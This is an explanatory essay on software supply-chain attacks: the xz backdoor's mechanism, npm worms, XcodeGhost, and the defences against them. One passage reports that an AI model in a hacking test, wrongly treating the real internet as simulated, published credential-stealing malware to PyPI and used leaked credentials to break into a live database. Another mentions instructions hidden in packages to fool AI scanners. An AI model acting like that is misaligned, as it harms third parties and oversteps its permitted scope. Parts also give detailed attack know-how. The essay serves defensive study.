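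Helsing acknowledges a similar gap in its own bootstrap, which ran inside a copy of Nix built by an ordinary, unaudited compiler. The company suggests rebuilding Nix with the new tools, comparing the result with the original, and repeating the work on independent systems. This applies Wheeler's idea of comparing unrelated systems, but with a much smaller starting point.

Drexel and colleagues think reproducible and bootstrappable builds can eradicate compromises of the build process if people also carry out "independent, exhaustive and periodic source code audits". An exhaustive audit would be a lot of work, because the build path includes several generations of GCC, old C libraries and dozens of patches. A self-copying backdoor in the source of any early compiler could pass into everything built after it, even if the build started from hex0.

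Guix's recipes contain a hash of each source archive, so Guix will reject a download that has been changed. An attacker might then try to change the recipe too, but Courtès describes how Guix checks, at every update, that an authorised developer has signed each change to the recipes. This protects users if someone breaks into the server that hosts the recipes, but not if an attacker can impersonate an authorised developer or force one to make a malicious change.

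## The xz utils backdoor

Requiring a signature from an authorised developer gives no protection when that developer is the attacker, as happened at XZ Utils, a set of compression programs found on nearly every Linux system. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of the project and in February 2024 published a release with a backdoor in its library, liblzma. The backdoor targeted a different program, the server through which people log in to Linux machines over a network.

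### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and for years he maintained the software alone and unpaid. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Cox dates Tan's first patch to 29 October 2021. That patch was harmless, and so was the next, which fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Collin was slow to deal with patches, and in April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining about this on the project's mailing list. Someone called Dennis Ens joined in a month later. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over the project.

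By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to pressure Collin.

By 30 December 2022, Tan could change the repository directly, and as The Intercept (2024) notes, nobody else had to approve those changes. Tan published a first release in March 2023. Much of the work was real. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 of Tan's patches across several GitHub projects.

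Two events in 2023 look like preparation for the backdoor. In June, someone using the name Hans Jansen sent patches that let liblzma choose between versions of a checksum function each time a program loads the library, a feature the backdoor later depended on. Jansen had no other presence online and returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored release, so an innocent explanation is hard to believe, though *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) leaves open whether the patches were a genuine improvement. In July 2023, Tan switched the new feature off in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with automatically generated inputs.

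### Two releases and a slow login

Cox dates Tan's addition of several test files to the repository to 23 February 2024. *Wolves in the Repository* dates the first malicious change a month earlier. Compression libraries are tested on damaged and unusual files, and xz had kept a folder of them since long before Tan arrived. According to the folder's description, many of the files were made by hand, so they had no more readable source. Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February. Debian added it to unstable, the branch where new versions first go, within two days, and Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40.

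The attacker then ran into two problems. On 29 February, a developer proposed a change to another library, libsystemd, that would have cut the link between liblzma and the ssh server. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults, began reporting errors in Red Hat's distributions that pointed to the backdoor's entry function. Tan published a fake fix as a distraction. The real fix came on 9 March, when Tan replaced the two test files that held the backdoor. Tan said that the originals had been made with random data and that a fixed starting value would make the new files easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed the same day, and Debian adopted it on 27 March.

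Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database who worked at Microsoft, had by then spent some time investigating odd symptoms on his Debian machines. Logins over ssh were using a lot of processor time, and he had seen Valgrind errors. A failed login attempt took 0.299 seconds with the old liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the new one. Freund says in his public warning of 29 March, quoted in full in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Patrakov, 2024), that he first suspected Debian's own package before he found that the fault came from the xz project. Most distributions that had picked up the new versions had them only in pre-release branches, and they quickly went back to older versions. Collin published a clean release on 29 May.

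Nobody has identified the person or group behind the name. In his book about the case, *Half a Second*, Mastronardi (2026) argues that perhaps nobody ever will. A few of Tan's commits (recorded changes to the repository) seemed to come from a time zone two or three hours ahead of UTC instead of the usual eight, which looked like a slip. Colomar (2024) checked them and called this a red herring. In the example he prints, Collin had written the change, and the time recorded for Tan's commit is identical to Collin's. The usual eight-hour offset matches China and several other places, but anyone can set a computer's clock to any zone. Freund thought it unlikely that someone had broken into Tan's computer, because Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various mailing lists.

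### From test data to compiled code

Like much Unix software, xz uses Autoconf, a tool that writes a script called `configure`. This script adapts the build to the machine it runs on. Maintainers usually generate `configure` and its support files when they prepare a release tarball and leave them out of the repository. The tarball therefore differs from the repository for an ordinary reason, and the attacker hid the trigger in that difference. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), also by Cox, explains how the build then put the backdoor into the library:

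1. The tarball contained an altered copy of a standard support file, `build-to-host.m4`. When someone ran `configure`, the added lines searched the source folder for a file with a certain pattern in it and found a test file that was supposedly corrupt.
2. They swapped some of its bytes back, which made it a valid compressed file, unpacked it with xz and ran the short script inside.
3. The short script cut pieces out of another test file, undid a simple substitution cipher and obtained a much longer script.
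4. The long script checked its surroundings. It went on only if the build was for Linux on 64-bit x86 processors, used GCC and the GNU linker, and appeared to be making a package for Debian or for a distribution that uses Fedora's package format. It then added lines to the build instructions, scattered so that nobody would see them together.
5. When the build reached liblzma, those lines extracted an object file, a piece of ready-compiled code, and linked it into the library. They also made one of liblzma's checksum routines call it.

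Someone who downloaded the tarball and compiled it by hand got a clean library. Freund suspected that this condition was there to hinder investigators.

The C source of liblzma contained no backdoor in either the tarball or the repository. Collin (Larhzu on GitHub) confirms that Tan made and signed both tarballs and that the code that set off the attack was never in the repository. The signatures did not expose the attack, but Cox points out that people could later use them to tell Tan's releases from Collin's.

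### How liblzma took over a function in the ssh server

OpenSSH, the usual software for remote logins, does not itself use the compression library liblzma. On many Linux systems, a program called systemd starts and supervises background services, including OpenSSH's server program, sshd. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd when it was ready. The modification used systemd's library, libsystemd, which loaded liblzma for other functions, so sshd started with liblzma in memory without needing it. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this modification, so the backdoor could not reach sshd there. Sending the notification takes very little code, and within weeks of the discovery OpenSSH's developers had written their own version without libsystemd.

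Loading liblzma was enough because of what happens when a program starts. A linker can copy a library's code into the program's binary (static linking), but more often it leaves the library in a separate file that many programs share (dynamic linking). At start-up, a program called the dynamic loader finds the shared libraries and places them in the new program's memory. The compiler can't determine where each function will end up, so the program makes its calls through the global offset table, a table of addresses that the loader fills in. A call to `RSA_public_decrypt` makes the processor jump to whatever address the table holds for that function.

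Some libraries contain several versions of one function. liblzma, for example, has a fast checksum routine for processors with certain instructions and a slower one for the rest. An indirect function, or ifunc, lets the library choose between versions when the program starts. The library supplies a small function called a resolver, which examines the processor and returns the address of the right version, and the loader puts that address in the table. The loader has to run the resolver to get the address, so code from the library runs before sshd's own code does.

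The table has to be writable while the loader fills it. Many programs have the loader look up every address at start-up and then make the table read-only, so that an attacker who later finds a memory bug can't redirect calls by overwriting it. sshd used this protection, which helped the backdoor by guaranteeing that the resolvers ran early, while the table was still writable.

In the backdoored liblzma, the checksum resolvers called code in the attacker's object file. This code checked that the program was `/usr/sbin/sshd` and that nobody seemed to be debugging it. The loader had not yet filled in sshd's entry for `RSA_public_decrypt`, so the backdoor used the loader's official monitoring feature, which reports each address as the loader finds it. When the loader reached `RSA_public_decrypt`, the backdoor put its own address in the entry and removed itself from the monitoring. During this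 process it also searched through lists of function names in memory, and Freund noticed the resulting slowdown.

`RSA_public_decrypt` checks digital signatures. Anyone who connects to sshd can make it call this function with a key of their choice before logging in, by sending a certificate. According to an early analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted by Patrakov, the replacement function looked for a hidden message inside that key, decrypted it, and checked that the attacker had signed it for this particular server. If so, it ran the command in the message. Otherwise it passed the call to the real function, and the login continued as normal. Only someone with the attacker's secret key could use the backdoor or scan the internet for servers that had it. Later analysis found that the backdoor could also let the attacker log in with any password.

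### If OpenSSH had been proved correct

Suppose that someone had verified the source code of sshd before all this. Leaving out the details, the theorem would be:

if sshd runs a command for client c, then c has logged in.

sshd relies on OpenSSL's cryptographic library, so the proof would have to assume that `RSA_public_decrypt` returns the right answer and has no other effect. It also needs an assumption so basic that the people writing the proof might never state it, namely that a call to this function reaches this function. If a is the address of the real function, then

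G[`RSA_public_decrypt`] = a

has to hold every time sshd makes the call. This requires that no other code in the process (the running program with everything loaded into its memory) alters the table. The xz backdoor broke that assumption and left the theorem true.

In Thompson's attack the compiled login program contained the backdoor, but in the xz attack neither the source nor the binary of sshd did, and the compiler had not been tampered with. Each row of the table assumes one more property that someone might have tried to prove.

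| Statement to prove | True with the backdoor installed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The source of sshd meets its specification | Yes | The attacker did not change it |
| The binary of sshd matches its source | Yes | The file on disk is clean |
| OpenSSL's signature check is correct | Yes | The real function is intact, but sshd no longer calls it directly |
| The source of liblzma meets its specification | Yes | The object file is not in the C source |
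| The binary of liblzma matches its source | No | It contains the attacker's object file |
| No library alters sshd's function table | No | liblzma does |

A proof about the sshd binary alone covers only the code in that file. When it runs, the binary jumps to an address in a table that the loader fills in. The proof's guarantees therefore depend on the loader and every library it loads, including those that sshd never calls.

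A proof of the original OpenSSH source would not cover Debian's modified version. Someone extending the proof would have to specify the notification function in libsystemd, and would naturally assume that calling it does not change the rest of sshd's memory. That assumption would have been correct, because the backdoor acted while the loader was running, before sshd called anything in libsystemd.

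Proofs could rule out this kind of attack only if they covered the loader and every library in the process. Using fewer libraries takes far less work. Cox calls Debian's looser attitude to dependencies a key enabler of the attack. A change to libsystemd that a developer proposed in February 2024 would apparently have defeated it, even if no one had known that the backdoor existed.

### Building from the repository

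GitHub automatically produces an archive of the repository for each release. For the two backdoored versions, this archive contained the malicious test files but not the altered support file, so building from it produced a clean liblzma. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on 28 March 2024. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) argues that distributions should use such archives wherever they can, since falsifying one would require breaking into GitHub.

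NixOS developers often do this already, but not for xz, which is one of the first programs the distribution builds. Building from the repository requires Autoconf to write the `configure` script, and in nixpkgs Autoconf depends on xz. The tarball avoids this circular dependency because it includes a finished script. Some maintainers also want to keep tarballs for their users' sake. Malka cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl and regards the extra files as a feature.

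An attacker with Tan's access could get around this defence by putting the trigger in the repository. Tan did sneak at least one piece of sabotage into it, which a build from the repository would have included. The xz build uses a tiny test program to check whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access it doesn't need. On 28 February 2024 Tan added a barely visible typing error that stopped the test program from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock as missing. The record lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error.

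Even so, hiding the change in the repository would have been harder. The repository's history shows every change with a date and an account name. A generated support file would also have looked out of place there, because the project leaves such files out, but it looked normal in the tarball. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen concludes that a careful packager could not have spotted it in the tarball. He shows that the tarball of a later, clean version contains dozens of files that are not in the repository, including a `configure` script of 26,434 lines and two other generated files of 11,524 and 8,488 lines. The best clue in the altered file was its serial number, 30, when other Debian packages had versions numbered 3 or 5. Tan had also added the test data without any tests that used it, but careless commits of that kind are common.

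### Rebuilding the tarball

A project that needs tarballs can make them reproducible, as PostgreSQL does, so that anyone can regenerate a tarball from the repository and compare it with the released one. For xz, this comparison would have revealed the altered `build-to-host.m4` at once, without anyone reading thousands of generated lines.

Reproducing a release tarball is hard for a project that didn't plan for it. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Simon Josefsson describes an automated system that rebuilds release tarballs. It succeeds for five projects whose releases he had prepared himself to be reproducible. He also tried the clean xz release 5.8.1. Some of its files came from an unusual version of the tool Libtool, which he traced to Arch Linux. But Arch had since moved to a newer version of another tool, Gettext, so he would have had to reconstruct an older Arch system to continue.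 He gave up, no longer sure that Collin had used Arch.

The method also depends on the maintainer, who in this case was the attacker. Tan could have left the tarballs unreproducible, as most are, without arousing suspicion. If a distribution insisted on reproducible tarballs, the attacker could move the trigger into the repository or into a common tool for generating the extra files.

### Malka's comparison of two builds

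Malka's own proposal accepts that the tarball and the repository will differ and asks whether the difference affects the finished program. Let r be the release tarball, g the archive that GitHub makes from the repository, and t the build tools. NixOS would first build xz from r, as it has to. Later, once Autoconf was available, it would build xz again from g and check that

build(r, t) = build(g, t).

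Manual pages and a ready-made `configure` script shouldn't change the compiled library, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate. Unlike a normal rebuild, this test compares builds from two sources. It requires no work from the project's maintainer.

Malka tried it on the backdoored version 5.6.1, and the two libraries were identical. The malicious script acts only when building a Debian or Fedora package, so it had done nothing. When he set the variable that the script checks for in a Fedora-style build, the libraries differed. The one from the tarball was 258 KB instead of 210 KB and contained the function `_get_cpuid`, the entry point of the backdoor.

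He admits that his title is a little catchy, since NixOS would not have detected this attack by running the test in its ordinary way. NixOS users were not in danger, because their copy of liblzma was clean. The same test in Debian's or Fedora's own build system would have found the backdoor in the first release that contained it, before Freund did. Each distribution would therefore need to run the test in the environment where it builds its real packages.

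The comparison also works only for packages that build reproducibly. In the nixpkgs snapshots from Malka's earlier study, xz always built reproducibly, but the shell bash did not until 2019 and GCC did not until 2021.

An attacker could defeat the scheme in several ways. If the trigger is in the repository, both builds contain the backdoor and match. The attacker could also write a script that detects the test and stays inactive, as the real one did on NixOS, though this is harder if the tested build is the one users receive. A malicious maintainer might introduce harmless differences between the two builds, so that every comparison raises a false alarm. Finally, the xz from the first build is already in use during the second. Malka notes that a trusting-trust attack could use it to make the two results look the same, but thinks this is too complex to be a realistic worry. He may be right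 about a single package, but xz is well suited to such an attack because it unpacks the source code of other basic tools.

### Searching binaries with AI

A user who has a binary but no source code or second build to compare it with has to search the machine code for a backdoor. This is slow for human experts, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how well AI systems do it. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs, including two web and network servers written in C and an ssh server called Dropbear. They then compiled the programs and removed the function names. AI agents had to say whether each binary contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, give the address of the function that held it. The agents could use standard tools that turn machine code into something like C.

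Claude Opus 4.6 did best in these first results, with 49%. Agents often began by looking for suspicious text or for functions that run other programs. Claude Opus 4.5 found one backdoor this way within five minutes, after noticing that a web server's library could start a command shell. In another task, Opus 4.6 located the malicious function and saw that it passed a command to a shell, but treated this as a normal feature of the program. It never checked the command's source, a packet that anyone on the network could send.

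Across all models, 28% of answers on clean binaries reported a problem that did not exist. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the same test, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the highest detection rate, 49%, but raised false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, detected 46% with no false alarms. The page lists no models released after early 2026, so its detection rates probably understate what current systems can do.

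If a distribution scans every package, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Suppose one of its 20,000 packages contains a backdoor. A false-alarm rate of 17% would mean investigating about 3,400 clean packages. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001%, which would mean fewer than one false alarm in every five complete scans. Finding no false alarms in a few dozen tasks is encouraging, but that is too few tasks to distinguish a rate of 0.001% from one of 1%.

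The xz backdoor would also have been harder to find than any of Grabowski and colleagues' backdoors. They did not try to disguise theirs, and a skilled person could have found them fairly easily. The usual first steps are to search for readable names such as `RSA_public_decrypt` and for an imported function that runs commands. Neither search would have found anything in the xz object file, because it stored such names in encoded form and located the function itself instead of listing it as an import.

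Lily, a tool that does not use AI, has achieved much lower false-alarm rates by comparing each version of a program with the one before it (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026, *Not In My Git Yard*). It uses fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Lily raises an alarm if an input makes the new version send the operating system a combination of requests that is unusual for that version and that the old version does not send when given the same input. In ten-minute runs on 13 programs, it detected 90% of backdoors in single commits, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and 83% in whole releases, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%.

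Kokkonis and colleagues did not test Lily on xz. A fuzzer has no realistic chance of producing a message with the attacker's signature, so it would not have triggered the hidden command. The researchers argue that code a fuzzer can't reach tends to attract attention, since developers look at reports of which lines their tests have missed. But the malicious code in xz arrived as an object file, so it had no source lines to appear in such a report.

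AI may be more useful once a comparison has narrowed the search. Kekäläinen suggests giving a language model the list of differences between two versions of a source package and asking it what looks suspicious. Malka's test would have provided an even better starting point for xz: two copies of one small library, 48 KB of unexplained code, and the name of a function that only one copy contained.

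## Poisoned packages and altered downloads

Jia Tan contributed to xz for more than two years before publishing the backdoor. Other attackers have reached users faster by offering an altered copy of a popular tool, taking over a package its author no longer wanted, or stealing the credentials developers use to publish software.

### XcodeGhost

Developers build iPhone apps with Xcode, Apple's programming tools. In 2015 many developers in China got Xcode from local file-sharing sites, which were faster than downloading from Apple. Attackers posted an altered copy, now known as XcodeGhost, on those sites and worked to make it the top Chinese-language search result for "Xcode download". The altered copy added malicious code to every iOS app it built. According to Cox, many developers used it, and the code got into at least two widely used apps.

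This has the same effect as a backdoored compiler, but the attackers didn't have to break into Apple or make the backdoor copy itself. A proof of an app's source would not have protected it, as with Thompson's login program. A verified library would not have helped either, because even if it arrived unchanged from its official source, XcodeGhost would put malicious code next to it in the same app.

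### event-stream

A registry is a public collection of packages that developers install by name. GitHub runs the largest, npm, which holds packages for the programming language JavaScript. People publish more than 30,000 packages there every day, by GitHub's count, and hundreds of these contain malicious code.

In 2018 the developer of event-stream, a small npm package with roughly two million downloads a week, handed it over to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The new maintainer added a dependency containing disguised malicious code. According to Cox, the code was meant to steal from bitcoin wallets in one mobile app, Copay. The attacker had encrypted the harmful part with a key taken from the description of Copay's own package, so it could not be decrypted in other programs.

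Suppose that someone had verified Copay's own code but not the packages it used. The theorem would have had this form:

if every package does only what its contract allows, then the wallet meets its specification.

The malicious package broke the condition by running in the same process as the wallet, just as liblzma did with sshd. This gave it access to the data that the verified code was protecting.

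If a malicious maintainer takes over a verified library, users could check each release by rerunning the proof. But package managers don't do this during installation, and the maintainer could also weaken the specification, so users would have to compare the new specification with the old one.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The npm worm Shai-Hulud, a program that spreads by itself, appeared in September 2025. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces it to a package called @ctrl/tinycolor. It spread in a loop:

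1. A developer installed an infected package, and a script in the package ran as part of the installation.
2. The script searched the computer for credentials, including tokens, which are strings that programs present instead of a password.
3. It sent the credentials to the attackers and also posted them in a public GitHub repository.
4. If it found a token for npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions of them.

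According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the worm got in through compromised maintainer accounts. GitHub learned of it on 14 September, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of it. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) names CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that had investigated the SolarWinds attack, among the victims.

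Verifying a program would not have protected its developer from an infected dependency, because the script ran during installation. The theorem covers what the program does when it runs, and by then the worm already had the developer's credentials. The worm could also have altered the source or the compiler on that machine.

If the worm had stolen a token from the maintainer of a verified library, it would have added an installation script and left the verified functions alone. All the proofs would still have succeeded when rerun, but the script would have infected anyone who installed the library.

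Fortinet dates the first reports of a second wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, to 24 November 2025. By then, GitHub had urged projects to adopt trusted publishing, in which a project's automated release process gets a short-lived token and uses it to publish to npm. This removes the need for long-lived tokens like those the worm had stolen.

On 11 May 2026 attackers got around this at TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries. They had proposed a change from their own copy of the repository, and one of TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. That code planted files in a store that the release process also used. At the next release, the process loaded these files, and the malicious code took the short-lived token from memory. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the code then published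 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, but TanStack admitted that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. By then the worm was spreading. It reached more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security.

A worm called ChainDrop followed in August. It entered through the release process of keyv, a package with 154 million downloads a week, and also used trusted publishing. Reports disagree on how far it spread. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian summary of findings by the security company StepSecurity, counts 444 packages and 2,212 malicious releases, whereas TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* takes its higher count from another company, Aikido. The install figure in the title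 of Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) measures how popular the packages normally are, and the number of infected computers must be far smaller.

Smaller incidents continued into the autumn. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases in September. On 8 October a variant reached the tensorlake package. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, warns that this variant deletes the victim's files if someone cancels the stolen GitHub tokens, which is normally the first step after a theft.

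### What AI has changed

Amazon's security researchers have linked four npm attacks, with medium confidence, to one group working for North Korea. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which MeriTalk dates to 29 July 2026, lists the packages: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios in March 2026. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. For the last three packages, the group gained access by deceiving a trusted maintainer. The attack on typo-crypto was small and probably a trial run. Its malicious file acted only when it received an input that began with a particular value, much like the trap door the Multics reviewers had imagined half a century earlier.

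The same post describes how generative AI is changing such attacks, though not specifically those by the North Korean group. Reviewers used to catch many malicious packages because the documentation was thin or the English was poor. With AI, an attacker can surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of tidy, well-documented code and invent a plausible history for the project. Every copy can be different, so a scanner has no fixed pattern to look for.

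AI has also made possible a new attack called slopsquatting. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malware under one of those names and wait for someone to install it. An AI agent that installs packages without human approval could download the malware by itself. Amazon also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to make AI scanners classify the code as safe. Its post gives no figures for how common any of these AI techniques are.

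An AI model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package on its own, according to an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. The model was taking a hacking test in which it had to break into a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and did have access.

A document in the test mentioned that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the Python package registry. The model decided to register it and upload a package that would steal credentials from any computer that installed it. It spent most of its session finding an email address that PyPI would accept. It then published three versions, which 15 outside computers installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically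 test new packages. One of these computers leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the live database of the company that owned it. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic first described this on 30 July as closer to an operational failure, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned. The researchers showed the evidence from the session to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, and these copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% of it that way. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet it was using was probably simulated.

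The conditions were unusual because Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that come with its released models, and the model had instructions to hack something. When the researchers replayed the session and stated clearly that the target was on the live internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In a simulated version of the test, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Still, in the original session the model found an unclaimed package name, opened the accounts it needed and published working malware with no human help, work that until recently took a skilled attacker.

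### Pinned hashes and the Go checksum database

The table shows which defences would have stopped each of the three original attacks, assuming that users carried out the checks.

| Defence | XcodeGhost | event-stream | Shai-Hulud (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | Yes, with a hash from Apple | Only until the next update | Only until the next update |
| Checksum database | Yes, if it held the hash of Apple's copy | No | No |
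| Signature | Yes | No | Only if the worm couldn't use the signing key |
| Transparency log | Yes, if users rejected unlisted files | No | No, but maintainers might have noticed sooner |
| Provenance attestation | Yes | No | Yes, for releases published directly with a stolen token |

A developer pins a dependency by recording its exact version and the hash of its file. If H is the hash function and h the recorded value, the package manager accepts a download x only if

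H(x) = h.

The server or network x came from then no longer matters. Debian checks source archives this way, so Jia Tan could not have altered an existing version of xz and had to publish a new one.

Someone still has to choose h, and choose it again at every update. A developer who had pinned a clean version of event-stream was safe until they updated to the malicious one and recorded its hash. During the first Shai-Hulud attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised developers, in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), to pin versions released before 16 September.

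Pinning is especially useful for verified libraries. If the people who checked a proof publish the hash of the source they checked, users can confirm that they downloaded that exact source. Installation scripts and other unverified files in the package need the same check.

Developers who pin hashes separately might still record different hashes for the same version, for example if an attacker has sent one of them an altered file. The Go checksum database, which Cox describes, prevents this by keeping one list for everyone. It works as follows:

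1. A developer's go command downloads a version of a package that the project has not used before.
2. The command asks the database for that version's hash.
3. If the database has no entry, it fetches the code itself, calculates the hash and stores it permanently.
4. The database signs its answer, and the command checks the signature with a public key that is part of its own source code.
5. The command compares the hashes, rejects the download if they differ, and otherwise saves the hash for next time.

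The third step is called trust on first use. The database accepts the first copy it finds of each version and makes sure later downloads match it. Even an attacker who breaks into the site hosting the code can't change an old version. But the first copy can be malicious. If event-stream had been a Go package, the database would have recorded the hash of the malicious release and ensured that everyone who downloaded that version got the same malicious code.

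### Signatures and transparency logs

A digital signature can authenticate a new release that nobody has pinned yet. Apple signs Xcode, so developers who checked the signature would have found that XcodeGhost was not Apple's copy. Cox calls protecting software in transit the closest this field has come to a true success. The remaining problem is knowing whose signature to expect.

A valid signature shows only whose key was used to sign a release, so a malicious release can have one. SolarWinds signed its update without knowing that it contained a backdoor. Jia Tan knowingly signed the backdoored xz releases. The new maintainer of event-stream was entitled to publish the package and could have signed the malicious version too. Signatures might have stopped Shai-Hulud if developers had kept their signing keys on separate devices. If the key was on the infected computer, or a release process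 signed automatically, the worm could have produced valid signatures.

A transparency log makes it harder to misuse a key or a database in secret. It is a public list to which its operator can only add entries, and the Go checksum database is organised as one. Suppose that a log has four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄. The operator combines them in pairs:

a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(a, b).

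Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and a. The user, who already has h₃, calculates b and then the root, and compares the result with the operator's published root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A similar proof shows that a newer root still covers every entry under an older one. If independent monitors compare the roots they receive, the operator can't show one victim a different log without a serious risk of discovery.

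None of this checks what the software does, so a log would have listed the malicious event-stream and Shai-Hulud releases like any others. But maintainers can watch the log for releases they did not make. That would have been useful to TanStack, which learned of the attack on it from outsiders.

### Provenance attestations

A signature from a maintainer does not show how the maintainer made the file. A provenance attestation is meant to record this. Three projects divide up the work: in-toto provides a standard format for signed statements about software, SLSA defines what a statement about a build should contain and how far users can rely on it, and Sigstore provides the signatures. A typical release goes like this:

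1. The build service gives the project's release process a short-lived token that names the repository and the release instructions.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new signing key to this identity.
3. The key signs a statement that a file with hash h came from a particular source revision, builder and set of instructions.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log.
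5. The user checks the file's hash and the signature, and also checks that the source and builder are the expected ones.

Without the last check, an attacker could attach a perfectly valid attestation from a repository of their own.

XcodeGhost would have had no attestation from Apple's build system. The original Shai-Hulud worm could publish directly with a stolen npm token, but users who required an attestation from the project's usual build process would have rejected such a release because it lacked one. The maintainer of event-stream, however, controlled the project and could have put the malicious code in the repository and built it through the normal process, producing a valid attestation.

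The TanStack attack got past this defence as most projects use it. The attackers' code ran inside the real release process, so the 84 malicious versions had valid attestations with the right repository, builder and instructions. Cross reports that the worm in tensorlake also generated valid attestations.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that StepSecurity said the packages carried attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disagreed, saying that npm's attestations only reach Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted service performs the build and users can authenticate the build record, but one build may still be able to influence another. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep them from accessing the signing key. SLSA is defending its own standard, but it is right that the Level 3 rules would have blocked the planted files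 the attack depended on.

Level 3 would not have stopped an attacker who put malicious code in the source or in a dependency. It can also shift trust to someone else, because projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by using shared build instructions and have to trust whoever controls them.

SLSA suggests two further checks. Both of the TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alarm for releases from failed runs would have gone off within minutes. Independent rebuilders could also have built the packages from the same source without the planted files and got different results. Attestations can make rebuilding easier by recording where the source is. In the PyPI study by Dietrich, White and colleagues, one of the two tools found no source repository for 1,400 of the 10,449 releases.

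### Slowing the worms down

A worm keeps growing only if each infected package infects more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. Defenders can therefore stop a worm by slowing its spread enough, even if they can't recognise it. In his April lecture *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, Cox (2026) called on npm to end its policy of always downloading the latest version of everything. He also asked why npm bothers with two-factor logins when a stolen token is enough to publish.

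GitHub has since addressed part of this. In May 2026 it introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. It also restricted the kind of shared storage that the TanStack attackers had used, and announced that version 12 of the npm program would stop running installation scripts unless the user approves them. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes.

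Staged publishing, which is optional, would have stopped the TanStack releases if the project had used it and the maintainers had checked the releases before approving them. ChainDrop came after most of these changes and still spread through installation scripts, presumably because many developers were using older versions of npm.

A three-day wait would have protected users from the malicious TanStack packages, which outsiders detected in 20 minutes. Waiting works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. Security companies do, which is why 15 computers installed Claude's package, though one of those companies was hacked as a result. A three-day wait would have done little against event-stream or xz, whose malicious code did nothing visible in most programs and went unnoticed for weeks.

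## seL4: checking the compiled kernel against its proved source

The developers of seL4 used a proof to compare what the compiled kernel's machine instructions do with what its source code means. Hashes, signatures, attestations and rebuilds do not make this comparison.

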